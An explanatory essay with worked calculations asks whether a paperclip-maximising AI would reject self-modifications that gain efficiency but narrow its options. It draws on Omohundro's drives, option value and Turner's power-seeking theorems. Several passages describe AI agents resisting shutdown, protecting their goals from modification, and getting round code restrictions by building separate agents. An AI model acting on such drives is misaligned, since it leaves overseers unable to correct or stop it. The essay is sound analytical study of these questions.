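# Whether an AI that maximises a fixed value function would reject efficiency gains that narrow its future options

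## The argument and the ideas it uses

An AI system that can rewrite its own program can, in principle, become better at one kind of work by giving up others. Whether it would do so depends on its goal. People who study the question often use the example of the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary system whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, credit the example to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, mentions paperclips alongside counting the grains of sand on Boracay and calculating the digits of pi, to illustrate that a highly intelligent machine could have a goal that no human shares.

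Suppose that such a system runs a plant that makes clips from steel, aluminium or plastic. It discovers a way to rebuild its machinery and software so that it makes steel clips much faster but can never again use any other material. Its aim would still be to make as many clips as possible. According to one line of reasoning, it would reject the rebuild, because an aluminium clip counts for as much as a steel one and the rebuild rules out every future in which the plant makes aluminium clips.

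### Scores and forecasts

The paperclip AI has a value function, a fixed rule that gives a number to each possible future as a whole. Here the number is how many clips are ever made. The AI does not know which future will follow from a given step, so it has to forecast. The expected value of a step is the average value of the futures that might follow, weighted by their probabilities. If a step has a one-half chance of leading to a million clips and otherwise leads to none, its expected value is 500,000 clips. A maximiser is an agent that takes the available step with the highest expected value.

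An agent forecasting the results of an action has to include what it will do later. A stockpile of steel is worth very little to an agent that will go on to ignore it. So an agent that places no value on itself can still have reason to care about its own code. Arbital's *Convergent strategies of self-modification* describes a paperclip-making agent whose code contains a shutdown procedure. The agent will not want the procedure to run, because shutting down would lead to fewer paperclips. Self-modification is any change an agent makes to its own program, hardware, knowledge or goals, including replacing itself with a successor. A maximiser judges self-modification by its expected value, as it does any other action.

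The phrase "value function" is a trap for anyone who reads further, since it has two meanings. Economists and most writers on AI safety call the fixed score for futures a utility function. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, "value function" means the forecast. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, define both. Their agent acts, observes the result and acts again, and the record of all this is a history. The score of a complete history is

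U = u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

where each u is a number between 0 and 1 for how well things stand at that moment, and γ, also between 0 and 1, gives later moments less weight. The forecast for taking action a after history h is

Q(h, a) = E[u + γV(h′)]

Here h′ is the history after the environment responds, u is the score at that moment, V(h′) is the forecast for everything afterwards given how the agent will then behave, and E is the average over the responses the agent considers possible. In the terms used here, U is the value function, and Q and V are expected values.

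The difference matters because only the score stays fixed. News of a steel shortage would lower the expected value of the rebuild without changing the rule "count the clips". An agent with a fixed value function can therefore change its mind about aluminium whenever it gets new information.

The argument requires only that an AI which is good at pursuing an objective will act as if it had goals, fears and reasons. It need not feel anything. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, notes that readers can take all such talk as metaphor.

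### The argument in four steps

Three more definitions allow an exact statement. An agent's future options are the plans it could still carry out after a given step. An efficiency gain is a higher score from the same resources on those plans. A narrowing modification is a self-modification that brings an efficiency gain and removes some future options. The argument then runs:

1. The agent judges every step, self-modifications included, by its present value function, and takes the step with the highest expected value.
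2. A narrowing modification removes futures that score well.
3. Losing futures that score well lowers expected value.
4. So the agent refuses the modification.

Premise 1 assumes an agent that forecasts the effects of changes to itself and judges them by its present standard. Formal models of self-modifying agents vary these assumptions. In one, a machine changes itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement, which is a stricter test than comparing averages. In another, an AI that might build a stronger successor has to predict how a system it has reason to distrust will behave. Premise 2 is partly an engineering question, and learning systems that alter themselves offer evidence on whether real improvements prevent a system from learning things it could otherwise have learned later.

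The argument depends mostly on premise 3. A numerical decision problem, in which a factory AI considers a specialised upgrade, tests whether the loss of good futures outweighs the gain in speed. It also tests how much option value (the extra expected value of keeping a choice open until more is known) adds to the loss. A theorem about counting futures is relevant to whether the number of good futures alone matters to an agent with one fixed goal. In bargaining, an agent may profit from losing an option when others can see that the option is gone. Competition can affect the comparison between refusing and accepting, because the future that an agent keeps by refusing may also contain rivals that accepted.

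### Omohundro's drives

The problem goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), which argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Goal-seeking systems would have a drive to improve themselves, and almost all of them would also protect their utility functions from modification. Omohundro had already named efficiency as one of four drives in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), along with self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. Bostrom, who developed the same idea, finds the word "drive" unhelpful because it suggests an inner tug that willpower might resist. He remarks that people file their tax returns to avoid trouble, and nobody would normally call that a drive.

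The case for self-improvement rests on how long its benefits last. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009) observed that a change to a system's own software or hardware affects its entire future, so a better algorithm means better performance forever. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) likewise argued that a system has to discover and install an efficiency gain only once to benefit from it for the rest of its life. The sooner it installs the gain, the more it benefits, so he expected such systems to move quickly. On this account, a system loses some of the benefit by hesitating, and anyone who predicts a refusal has to account for that loss.

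The same standard gives an agent a reason to protect its goals. Omohundro's example is a robot that values only winning games of chess. If someone tried to make it value checkers as well, it would resist, because it would then play less chess. This tendency is usually called goal preservation, though Bostrom calls it "goal-content integrity". He argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later. Everitt and colleagues later turned the argument into formal proofs, which hold only for agents that evaluate the future in a particular way.

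Both drives presuppose that an advanced AI would behave as a maximiser. Omohundro expects this because any other behaviour would leave the AI open to exploitation. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, using up its resources without ending up any better off by its own standards, and other agents can profit from the flaw. A system able to inspect itself would therefore try to remove such flaws, even those nobody has yet exploited, if the repair does not take too many resources. Bostrom accepts this reasoning but doubts how widely it applies. An agent that does not expect to meet a clever exploiter, or that declines to bet, loses little by keeping some incoherent beliefs, and it saves the effort of fixing them. The pure maximiser is therefore best understood as a limiting case, and premise 1 is more an assumption about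 the agent than a forecast about any particular machine.

### One modification, two drives

The two drives can conflict over a single modification. Suppose the paperclip AI could speed up its planning by replacing its clip counter with a cruder one that registers only steel clips. It would plan faster from then on, but the faulty counter would permanently misdirect it. In the talk, Omohundro described efficiency gains as really good for a system, but warned that a change which subtly alters its goals could make it behave very badly, from its current perspective, throughout its future. He concluded that such systems would study themselves in detail before they altered anything.

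The drive for efficiency and the drive to keep options open both follow from the same value function, so neither automatically overrides the other. The agent can measure both effects in paperclips and compare them. Omohundro's exceptions to the drive to preserve goals support this. A system facing shutdown may accept a change of goals if shutdown would be worse by its present goals, and a very poor system might accept payment to adopt a marketer's goals.

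An agent might even delete part of its own value function to save the resources needed to store it. Omohundro allowed that when storage takes significant resources, the agent might delete portions it believes it will never use, though he thought the situation unlikely. Bostrom's condition is that the resources needed to store or process a part of the utility function must be large compared with the chance that this part will ever make a difference. (Both also recognise that an agent may change its goals to make a credible commitment to others.) The storage case closely resembles the steel offer, because the agent gives up something it might one day need in return for a leaner system. It differs in that the agent deletes part of its goal.

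### The goal, the ability and the range of choices

A modification may change an agent's goal, its ability to pursue that goal, or the range of choices it will have later. The crude clip counter changes the goal. Better scheduling software that leaves every material usable changes only the ability. Everitt and colleagues describe this second kind of change when they note that some self-modifications could save computing time while the agent behaves in essentially the same way. The steel rebuild improves ability but also narrows the agent's later choices, and the dispute is about that narrowing.

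Goal preservation does not determine whether the AI would reject the efficiency gain. Bostrom restricts it to final goals and adds that an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns more. Working with aluminium was only ever a subgoal for the paperclip AI, so preserving its final goal does not require it to keep its aluminium tools.

Behaviour alone will not always reveal whether a rebuild has changed an agent's goal or only its abilities. Everitt and colleagues point out that any way of acting is optimal for some utility function, namely one that gives the highest score to acting that way. A successor that never touches aluminium because it lacks the tools may therefore act exactly like one that has come to value avoiding aluminium. The agent making the choice has little reason to care which change occurs, since it counts the clips in either future. But if the rebuild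 altered the goal, the agent might refuse in order to protect that goal, and the refusal would show nothing about lost options. The offer therefore has to leave the goal intact.

The modification also has to remove the option permanently, which is difficult. Omohundro doubted that making a determined system averse to changing its own code would stop it from improving itself. The system might build a separate agent to do the forbidden computations, or run a new layer of software on top of the old one. A steel-only plant could likewise commission an aluminium-working plant next door. A modification narrows an agent's options only if it also blocks these workarounds or makes them take too many resources to be worth using.

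Existing work discusses similar trades. Bostrom describes better technology as more efficient ways of turning given inputs into valued outputs, and stresses that an agent must weigh the benefit against what it takes to obtain the technology, learn to use it and fit it to what the agent already has. In the narrowing argument, the agent must also weigh the plans that the technology rules out. Bostrom also gives the example of the sea squirt larva. It swims until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there permanently and then digests part of its brain, which it now needs less. Omohundro's "resource balance principle" is a rule for how much of a capability to keep. It requires each subsystem to contribute equally to expected utility at the margin. A plant that followed it would move floor space from aluminium to steel until the last square metre added the same number of expected clips in either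 use. It could later move the floor space back, which would be impossible after the steel rebuild.

The four-step argument itself is a reconstruction from these ideas. The nearest thing to its third premise is a remark by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who model an agent acting in a universe divided into regions, where the resources it holds determine which actions it can take. Resources, they reason, only add to the agent's freedom of action, so they are never detrimental. The mathematics behind this is short. If every plan in a set A also belongs to a larger set B, then

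max U over A ≤ max U over B

and the best plan in the larger set scores at least as well as the best plan in the smaller one. Read in reverse, the inequality captures what is attractive about the narrowing argument: take plans away, add nothing, and the best remaining plan cannot be better than before.

Premise 3 is stronger than this. The two sides of the inequality can be equal, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares give a resource positive value only when the best available strategy includes an action that requires it. The steel rebuild also adds plans, since the old plant could not make steel clips at the new speed, so the options after the rebuild are not a subset of the options before it. And the agent in their model knows exactly what each action will do, so it gains nothing by waiting to find out whether steel will run out.

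## A factory AI offered a specialised upgrade

Suppose the paperclip AI has ten days of production left before its plant closes. In its current flexible form, it makes 100 clips a day from whatever material is available. After the steel-only rebuild, it would make 130 clips a day if the steel supply holds and 40 a day from scrap if the supply fails. The AI assigns probability p to the supply holding. At the end of day one, it will learn for certain whether the supply will hold, and the answer will not change over the remaining nine days. The rebuild takes no time, uses no resources and is permanent.

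An AI that can rebuild itself today can usually do so tomorrow too, so it has three plans to compare, whereas the four-step argument covers only accepting and refusing.

### Now, never or tomorrow

If the AI upgrades at once, it makes 1,300 clips with steel and 400 without. If it never upgrades, it makes 1,000 in either case. If it waits, it makes 100 clips on day one and then chooses with the news in hand, running for nine days at 130 clips if the steel is secure and at 100 if it is not. The expected totals are:

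- upgrade now: 1,300p + 400(1 − p) = 400 + 900p
- never upgrade: 1,000
- wait a day, then decide: 100 + 1,170p + 900(1 − p) = 1,000 + 270p

| Probability that steel holds | Upgrade now | Never upgrade | Wait a day, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 850 | 1,000 | 1,135 |
| 0.8 | 1,120 | 1,000 | 1,216 |
| 0.98 | 1,282 | 1,000 | 1,265 |

With an 80 per cent chance of steel, waiting is the best plan, beating upgrading now by 96 clips, and never upgrading, as the narrowing argument predicts, is the worst. Upgrading now beats never upgrading if p, the chance of steel, exceeds 2/3, but the AI will upgrade now rather than wait only if p exceeds 20/21, or about 0.952.

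Waiting is better than never upgrading at every p above zero, because an AI that waits can still turn the rebuild down on day two. At p = 0.8, the news is good in four cases out of five, and the AI then accepts the rebuild and gives up aluminium for ever. Nine more days of mixed materials would have brought a respectable 900 clips, but the AI gives up that option because the steel plan brings 1,170.

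If the offer lapses before the news arrives, the AI must accept now or never, and it refuses outright whenever p is below 2/3. But refusing also removes every future in which the plant makes 130 clips a day, and those futures score well. Losing good futures therefore can't be enough to rule out a step, because the AI could then neither accept nor refuse.

### What a day's delay is worth

Waiting a day loses the factory AI little, although Omohundro expected such systems to install efficiency gains quickly. At p = 0.8, the rebuilt plant would make an average of 112 clips on day one (0.8 × 130 + 0.2 × 40), so waiting loses 12 expected clips. From day two onwards, the two plans differ only if the steel has failed, in which case the AI that waited makes 60 more clips a day. The chance of failure is one in five, so waiting gains an average of 12 clips a day, or 108 over nine days. Subtracting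 the 12 lost on day one leaves the advantage of 96.

A longer future gives the AI more reason to wait, because a mistaken upgrade would do damage every day, while a day's delay loses only one day's gain. If the AI had N days instead of ten, with the news still arriving after day one, upgrading at once would be best only if p exceeded 2N/(2N + 1). For a hundred days, this threshold is about 0.995.

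Waiting is worth less to the AI when news about the steel takes longer to arrive. If the news takes m days, the waiting plan is worth 1,240 − 24m clips at p = 0.8. At five days this equals the 1,120 clips from upgrading now, and with any longer delay the AI does better to risk upgrading immediately.

The weight that the AI gives to later days (the γ in the formula for U) has a similar effect. At p = 0.8 the choice is between 12 clips today and 12 clips on each of nine later days. If every day counted half as much as the one before, those nine days would together be worth slightly less than 12 clips, and the AI would upgrade at once. With a γ much above one half, it would wait. *AGI is likely to be cautious*, a forum post about a paperclip maximiser, argues that such an AI would learn about the universe before doing anything irreversible, and likewise guesses that caution becomes more likely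 as γ rises. A commenter objected that the post had not analysed the value of information or explained why caution would be optimal, and the author accepted the objection as fair. The factory calculation partly supports the post, since the AI waits at p = 0.8 but not at p = 0.98. The post also allows that an AI might think disaster so improbable that it would go ahead.

### Option value

Economists worked out this trade-off while studying irreversible damage to the environment. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974) introduced what many economists now call quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

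Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest version. Someone has to choose whether to preserve or develop a tract of land in each of two periods. Development is irreversible, and the decision maker learns the benefits of both uses only at the start of the second period. Write B₁ and B₂ for the benefits in the two periods, 0 for preserved land, 1 for developed land and θ for whatever is still unknown. The two choices are then worth:

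- preserve for now: B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]
- develop now: B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

Only the first line contains a maximum, because the owner still has a choice only if the land has been preserved. The flexible plant corresponds to preserved land, and the steel-only plant corresponds to developed land.

Fisher compares this with a common shortcut, which replaces the uncertain future benefits with their averages before choosing. Preserving then appears to be worth B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}. The shortfall is the option value:

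E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]} ≥ 0

An AI that took the shortcut at p = 0.8 would value waiting at 1,108 clips, less than the 1,120 from upgrading immediately, so it would upgrade a day too soon. Fisher says that generations of benefit-cost analysts, himself included, have calculated this way.

A table accounts for the missing 108 clips. Each entry is the number of clips the AI would make over the last nine days, multiplied by the probability of the news in that row.

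| News after day one | Upgrade | Stay flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Steel holds (0.8) | 936 | 720 |
| Steel fails (0.2) | 72 | 180 |
| Total | 1,008 | 900 |

If the AI decides before the news, it must choose a whole column, and the better column is worth 1,008. If it decides afterwards, it can choose the better entry in each row, which gives 936 + 180 = 1,116. Deciding later can never be worse, because the AI could still pick both entries from the same column.

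This comparison is also the core of a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, states that the expected utility of an informed decision is never below that of an uninformed one, and is higher if there is any chance that the information will affect the decision. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the theorem in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

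Uncertain news can also justify waiting. Skyrms describes how Paul Graves extended the result to observations that only shift an agent's probabilities. Suppose day one brings a forecast of the steel supply that is right nine times in ten, and no better news will follow. Waiting is still worth about 1,184 clips at p = 0.8. The forecast needs to be right only slightly more than 70 per cent of the time for waiting to beat upgrading now.

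Fisher stresses that option value in this sense does not depend on risk aversion. The paperclip AI is indifferent to risk, but it would still wait for news about the steel.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck reached a similar result for business investment in a 1994 book. In their basic model, which Fisher reproduces, a firm decides whether to sink money into a factory that will produce one widget per period for ever. The price of widgets will go up or down next period and then stay there. The firm can invest now and collect this period's revenue, or wait until it knows the price. Dixit and Pindyck compare the opportunity to invest to a call option, a contract that gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Fisher treats their option value as equivalent to the environmental one. The chance to wait has value only because the firm expects to learn something while it can still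 act on it.

In the factory the two measures can differ. At p = 0.8, the news adds 108 clips to the waiting plan, but the chance to postpone adds only 96, because without that chance the AI would have upgraded at once for 1,120 clips. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, similarly distinguishes option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole. The AI makes the same choice whichever measure it uses.

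It could also hedge by rebuilding half its machines now and deciding about the rest tomorrow. The expected total would be 1,168 clips, halfway between the two plans, so an AI that counts every clip equally gains nothing by hedging. Other agents may behave differently. Hanemann warns that some conclusions about option value need changing when the decision maker can choose any level of development instead of all or nothing. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* also finds that the reason to delay can fail for an agent with a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution, one that is very reluctant to accept less in one period for more in another. The paperclip AI has no such reluctance, since it would give up one clip today for two tomorrow.

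### An upgrade that the AI can undo

Suppose now that the AI can reverse the rebuild after day one by spending resources worth k clips. If it upgrades at once and the steel holds, it makes 1,300 clips as before. If the steel fails, it makes 40 clips on day one, pays k, and makes 900 over the other nine days. The expected total is:

1,300p + (940 − k)(1 − p)

At p = 0.8 this comes to 1,228 − 0.2k, which is more than the 1,216 clips from waiting as long as k is under 60. The AI gains 12 expected clips on day one and accepts a one-in-five chance of losing k clips.

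For other probabilities, upgrading at once is best when p exceeds (60 + k)/(90 + k). If the AI can undo the rebuild without loss (k = 0), the threshold is 2/3, above which the rebuilt plant's expected output on day one exceeds 100 clips. The AI can then ignore the future and choose whichever plant has the higher expected output today. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* concludes the same about firms: when an investment is fully reversible, a firm need only compare current net revenue with the current opportunity cost of its capital, and uncertainty does not affect the timing.

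After a steel failure, the AI would make 900 clips in nine days with the old machinery and 360 with the new, so it would sacrifice at most 540 clips to change back. If changing back required a larger sacrifice, the upgrade would be effectively permanent and the threshold would return to 0.952.

Permanence is therefore a matter of degree. If the AI could get round the loss by commissioning an aluminium plant next door, k would be the resources spent on that plant. If k were 300 clips, the AI would upgrade at once only if p were above 0.923. The OECD describes the business equivalent as "dedicated" equipment, which has one specific use and cannot readily be converted to another.

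Being able to reverse the upgrade for free matters less if the AI can wait before accepting it. At p = 0.8, free reversal raises the AI's best expected total only from 1,216 to 1,228 clips. If the offer were about to lapse, free reversal would add 108 clips, because the AI would otherwise have to choose between a permanent upgrade and none.

### A longer list of plans is never worse

The steel rebuild removes options but also adds speed. To isolate the effect of losing options, we can imagine a rebuild that removes aluminium and plastic but keeps steel clip production at the old rate of 100 a day. Accepting it immediately would give an expected total of 400 + 600p clips, or 880 at p = 0.8, against 1,000 for the flexible plant. It never does better, and it does equally well only if the steel is certain (p = 1).

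The general rule is that removing options, with nothing else changed, can never raise the best attainable expected value for a lone agent with constant goals, correct forecasts and free deliberation. The proof extends the inequality between a set of plans A and a larger set B that contains it. Whatever news e arrives, the best plan left in A cannot have a higher expected value than the best plan in B. If that holds for every possible piece of news, it also holds on average:

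E[max over A of Q(a, given e)] ≤ E[max over B of Q(b, given e)]

The two sides are equal if the best plan survives and the agent has nothing more to learn. Such an agent will follow one plan to the end, so it could lose every other plan, however many there are and however well they score, without reducing the expected number of clips. If the agent may still learn something relevant, it needs the best plan for each thing it might learn. In the factory, it needs fast steel production in case the supply holds and aluminium in case the supply fails. It could scrap the plastic line at no loss if plastic were never faster than aluminium and never available when aluminium was not.

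In all other cases, the AI loses option value through the removal. It should upgrade at once if the efficiency gain, calculated as though no more news would come, is larger than this loss. At p = 0.8 the gain is 12 clips and the loss is 108, so the AI waits. At p = 0.98 the gain is about 28 clips and the loss is about 11, so it upgrades. If no news were coming, there would be no option value to lose, and the AI would upgrade at p = 0.8 as well.

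Premise 3 therefore holds in many cases where a modification only removes options, but it leaves out the efficiency gain.

David Kreps studied the value of a longer list of options in 1979 under the name "preference for flexibility". A diner who must choose tonight where to eat tomorrow, but does not know whether she will want fish or pasta, prefers a restaurant that serves both to one that serves just fish or just pasta. Ahn and Sarver note in a paper on flexibility and random choice that economists since Kreps have taken this preference as a sign that people anticipate uncertain future tastes. The paperclip AI's taste never changes, but it is uncertain about the steel supply. Like the diner, it values the longer list because it cannot yet tell which option will turn out best.

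### What the rule takes for granted

The argument requires the AI's goal to stay constant. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends Kreps's analysis to agents that sometimes prefer commitment. A diner who expects to be tempted by a dessert she would rather not eat may choose a restaurant that does not serve it. The paperclip AI would have a similar reason to remove an option only if it expected someone to change its goal. Suppose its plastic line makes 60 clips a day, 40 fewer than it could otherwise make, and that after the change it would count every plastic clip as two. It would then run the plastic line, because 60 plastic clips would score 120. By its present count it would lose 40 clips a day, and it could prevent the loss by scrapping the plastic line before the change.

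The agent must also expect to use its options well. Skyrms points out that Good's proof assumes the agent is certain it will update its beliefs correctly and then choose the best act. His counterexample is a compulsive loser, who learns correctly from the evidence and then picks the worst act available. A factory AI could have a milder form of this defect. Suppose a scheduling fault sent it to the slow plastic line one day in ten, and it lost 40 clips each time. Removing the line would then gain it 40 expected clips over ten days, though repairing the fault would be better still, if it could do so.

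An agent can also misjudge the world. Ahn and Sarver describe both an agent that correctly anticipates its later choices and one that completely overlooks some of the circumstances that arise when it has to choose. An AI that never considered a steel shortage would in effect set p at 1, expect 1,300 clips and upgrade at once. If p were really 0.8, it would average 1,120 clips, 96 fewer than if it had waited. This kind of mistake makes an agent too willing to give up options.

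Waiting for news is worthwhile only if finding out does not spoil the thing being checked. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When asked whether it is still dry, he says yes, because he lit it a little while ago to make sure. The factory AI would make the same mistake if it tested the steel supply with an order large enough to empty the supplier's warehouse.

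Good's theorem also depends on how an agent calculates expected value. Good used the statistician L. J. Savage's decision theory, in which an act is not evidence about how the world already is. An act can be such evidence in Richard Jeffrey's alternative, now usually called evidential decision theory, and Skyrms uses a variant of Newcomb's problem to show that the theorem then fails. An experimenter has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she predicted that the subject would take that box alone and leave a visible thousand dollars in another. She offers a free look inside the closed box and warns that her predictions are just as accurate for people who look. A follower of Jeffrey's theory will presumably decline, because he knows that he would take both boxes whatever he saw, and that taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty. This problem does not arise in the factory,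 because the AI's decision to wait is not evidence about the steel.

The requirement that the agent be alone matters because other agents may react to its options, and the agent may then gain by giving one up.

### When thinking uses up clips

So far, the AI has compared its plans without using any time or computing power. In a real system, comparing plans takes both, so a shorter list can be better even if the machinery runs no faster.

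In a modified version of the factory, the steel delivery fails each morning with probability s. With steel, the plant makes 100 clips a day. Without it, the plant makes 100 if it has kept its aluminium line and 40 if it has not. An AI that has kept the line compares the two materials every morning, before it knows whether the steel will arrive, and the comparison uses resources that would otherwise have made two clips. This flexible plant therefore makes 98 clips a day, while a steel-only plant has nothing to compare and averages 100 − 60s. The AI makes more clips on average without aluminium whenever s is below 1/30. If steel fails one morning in a hundred, for example, the steel-only plant averages 994 clips over ten days and the flexible one makes 980.

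In general, if C is what an agent spends on considering a list of plans, the shorter list A beats the longer list B when:

C(B) − C(A) > E[best in B] − E[best in A]

The right-hand side is never negative, which is the earlier rule. The left-hand side was zero as long as deliberation was free.

The AI could keep the aluminium line but stop thinking about it. It could run on steel by default and compare materials only when an alarm signalled a failed delivery. If running the alarm reduced output by a tenth of a clip a day, this plan would average about 99.9 clips a day at s = 1/100, compared with 99.4 for the steel-only plant and 98 for the plant that compares materials every morning. The output lost to deliberation is therefore a good reason to ignore options, but a weaker reason to destroy them. An agent that could ignore any plan without using resources would never be worse off for having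 more plans to choose from.

But ignoring a plan safely can take resources. The agent needs a way to detect the rare morning when aluminium matters, and it has to work out what to leave out. If the alarm used up *a* clips a day, deleting aluminium would beat ignoring it only when *a* exceeded 58*s*, so the upkeep would have to be large compared with the chance that the option would ever be needed. Bostrom's condition for deleting part of a value function has the same form.

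## Whether the number of good futures matters to one fixed goal

The steel rebuild takes away two materials, and the paperclip AI can work out what each would have been worth. A modification to a larger system might remove thousands of futures, too many to examine one by one. Whether removing more good futures gives an agent more reason to refuse a modification depends on the agent's goal. A well-known theorem seems to suggest that it holds for any goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved that in many environments most goals make it best for an agent to keep a range of options available.

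### A fork with one end state on the left

In a simple example, an agent at a fork can take either of two equally long corridors. The left one leads to a single end state, A, and the right one leads to a choice of B, C or D. The agent stays permanently in whichever end state it enters, and only that state's score matters to it.

If the four scores are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each end state is equally likely to have the highest score, whatever the distribution's shape. The best end state is therefore on the right with probability 3/4.

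Turner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without random draws. There are 24 ways to assign any four different scores, such as 10, 7, 4 and 1, to the end states. The agent should go left in the six cases where A gets the highest score, and right in the 18 where B, C or D gets it.

The general proof takes each assignment in which left is best and exchanges the scores of A and B. Right is then best, because B has the score that made A the winner. Every assignment that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, so right is best in at least as many assignments as left. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the assignments.

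A single swap guarantees only that at least half of the assignments favour going right. In the fork, A can also trade places with C or D, so every assignment that favours left has three partners that favour right instead of one. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, confirmed that such extra symmetries strengthen the result, and raised the guaranteed share to three-quarters for a graph with one end state on one side and three on the other. They add that perhaps only one goal in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately, because death leads to a single "game over" state while a surviving player can still reach thousands of others.

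### The symmetry conditions

The swap must turn everything the agent could do on the left into something it could do on the right. Turner and colleagues describe each way of acting by a record of which states the agent visits and when, with less weight on later visits. The swap exchanges some states in pairs and leaves the rest alone, and it must turn every record on the left into a record on the right. In the fork, it exchanges the two corridors with each other and A with B. The agent must also have no way into either region except by choosing that side at the fork.

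Small changes can break the copy. If the right-hand corridor were one step longer, the agent would reach B later than it could reach A, and no exchange of states would make the records match. The theorem would then no longer apply to an agent that cares about delay.

The size of the majority depends on how far ahead the agent looks. An agent that cares only about the next state (γ = 0) compares the two corridors, which are equally likely to have the higher score, so the extra end states on the right bring no advantage. If the agent cares only about its long-run average score (γ = 1), the conditions are easier to meet, because only the states and loops in which it could remain forever have to match. Turner and colleagues expect this to be fairly common, for instance in a building with several similar rooms.

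The route that leaves more options open is not always best for most goals. An appendix to the same paper describes an agent with two routes, one to a position from which it can reach three end states and the other to a position from which it can reach only two of them. The paper defines the power of a position, roughly, as the average over possible goals of the best result the agent could get from there. If scores are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the wider position has a power of 3/4 and the narrower one 2/3. Yet the narrower route is best for two-thirds of goals, because the wider one is a detour unless the third end state is the best.

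### One agent with a known goal

These results concern how many goals favour each side, but the paperclip AI has only one goal. Suppose A would bring it ten million clips, and B, C and D would bring seven million, four million and one million. The AI goes left to reach A. If 997 more end states appeared on the right, each worth less than ten million clips, it would still go left, even though 1,000 out of every 1,001 ways of assigning the scores to end states would favour going right.

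Turner and colleagues recognise this, and give the example of a goal that rewards only a state on the left, for which going left is optimal with probability 1. They write that their results also apply to individual reward functions (rules that give each state a score). By this they mean that most ways of rearranging any one function's scores among the states favour the side with more options, but the agent acts only on the function it has.

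Thorstad (2026) bases an objection on this point in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He imagines an agent that shuts itself down because it scores being shut down at 3 and everything else at 2 or less. Most rearrangements of its scores would favour staying on, but the agent "maximizes her values and not involutions thereof" (an involution here swaps scores in pairs).

A defender of the theorem can answer that it concerns which agents designers are likely to produce. If most rearrangements of the scores favour staying on, a designer who gets the scores slightly wrong will probably produce an agent that resists shutdown. Thorstad replies that this depends on how training produces goals. He gives the example that he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but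 it hardly makes him more likely to have become a criminal. Turner and colleagues accept that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to find one without bad incentives.

This dispute is about what an outsider should predict without knowing an AI's goal, but an AI deciding whether to accept a modification that narrows its options knows its own goal. If it also knows which future best serves that goal, it has no reason to care how many other futures the modification removes.

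### When the agent learns the scores later

The paperclip AI may be certain that it wants clips and still not know which of 99 factory designs would make the most. If it will find out before it has to build one, the number of designs does matter to it, and random scores are a reasonable model of its own uncertainty.

Suppose the AI must accept or refuse a modification today, before it learns anything about the designs. The modification would leave it able to build only nine of the 99, but would multiply the output of each by some factor. How large must the factor be for the AI to accept?

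If the scores are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the best of n designs scores less than x only when all n do, which has probability xⁿ. The expected best is therefore

∫₀¹ (1 − xⁿ) dx = n/(n + 1)

For n = 1 and n = 2 this gives 1/2 and 2/3, values that Turner and colleagues use in their calculations of power. The expected best is 0.99 with 99 designs and 0.90 with nine, so an efficiency gain of 10 per cent makes up for the loss of 90 designs. If the AI had started with a million designs and kept nine, it would have needed a gain of only about 11 per cent. Doubling efficiency would be enough even if the modification left a single design.

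The AI needs a much larger gain if most designs are mediocre and a few are extraordinary. In a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, the probability that a score exceeds x is 1/x² for any x above 1. Three-quarters of designs then score less than 2, but one in 10,000 scores more than 100. The expected best of n is

n · B(n, ½) ≈ √(πn)

where B is the beta function. This comes to 17.66 for 99 designs and 5.39 for nine, so the AI would need to become about 3.3 times as efficient. Unlike the uniform average, which levels off just below 1, this one keeps growing with the square root of the number of designs. Between these cases is the exponential distribution, in which high scores become rare quickly but have no upper limit.

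| Distribution of scores | Expected best of 99 | Expected best of 9 | Efficiency must rise by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 5.18 | 2.83 | 1.83 |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 17.66 | 5.39 | 3.28 |

A real factory has a limited amount of metal, so its scores have a limit, and Turner and colleagues likewise define power only for bounded rewards. But good futures can still be rare. Suppose each design either works and scores 1, or fails and scores 0. If half of all designs work, nine designs will almost certainly include a working one, and an efficiency gain of 0.2 per cent makes up for the loss. If only one design in a hundred works, the chance of having at least one working design falls from 63 per cent to just under 9 per cent, and the AI would have to become 7.3 times as efficient to compensate.

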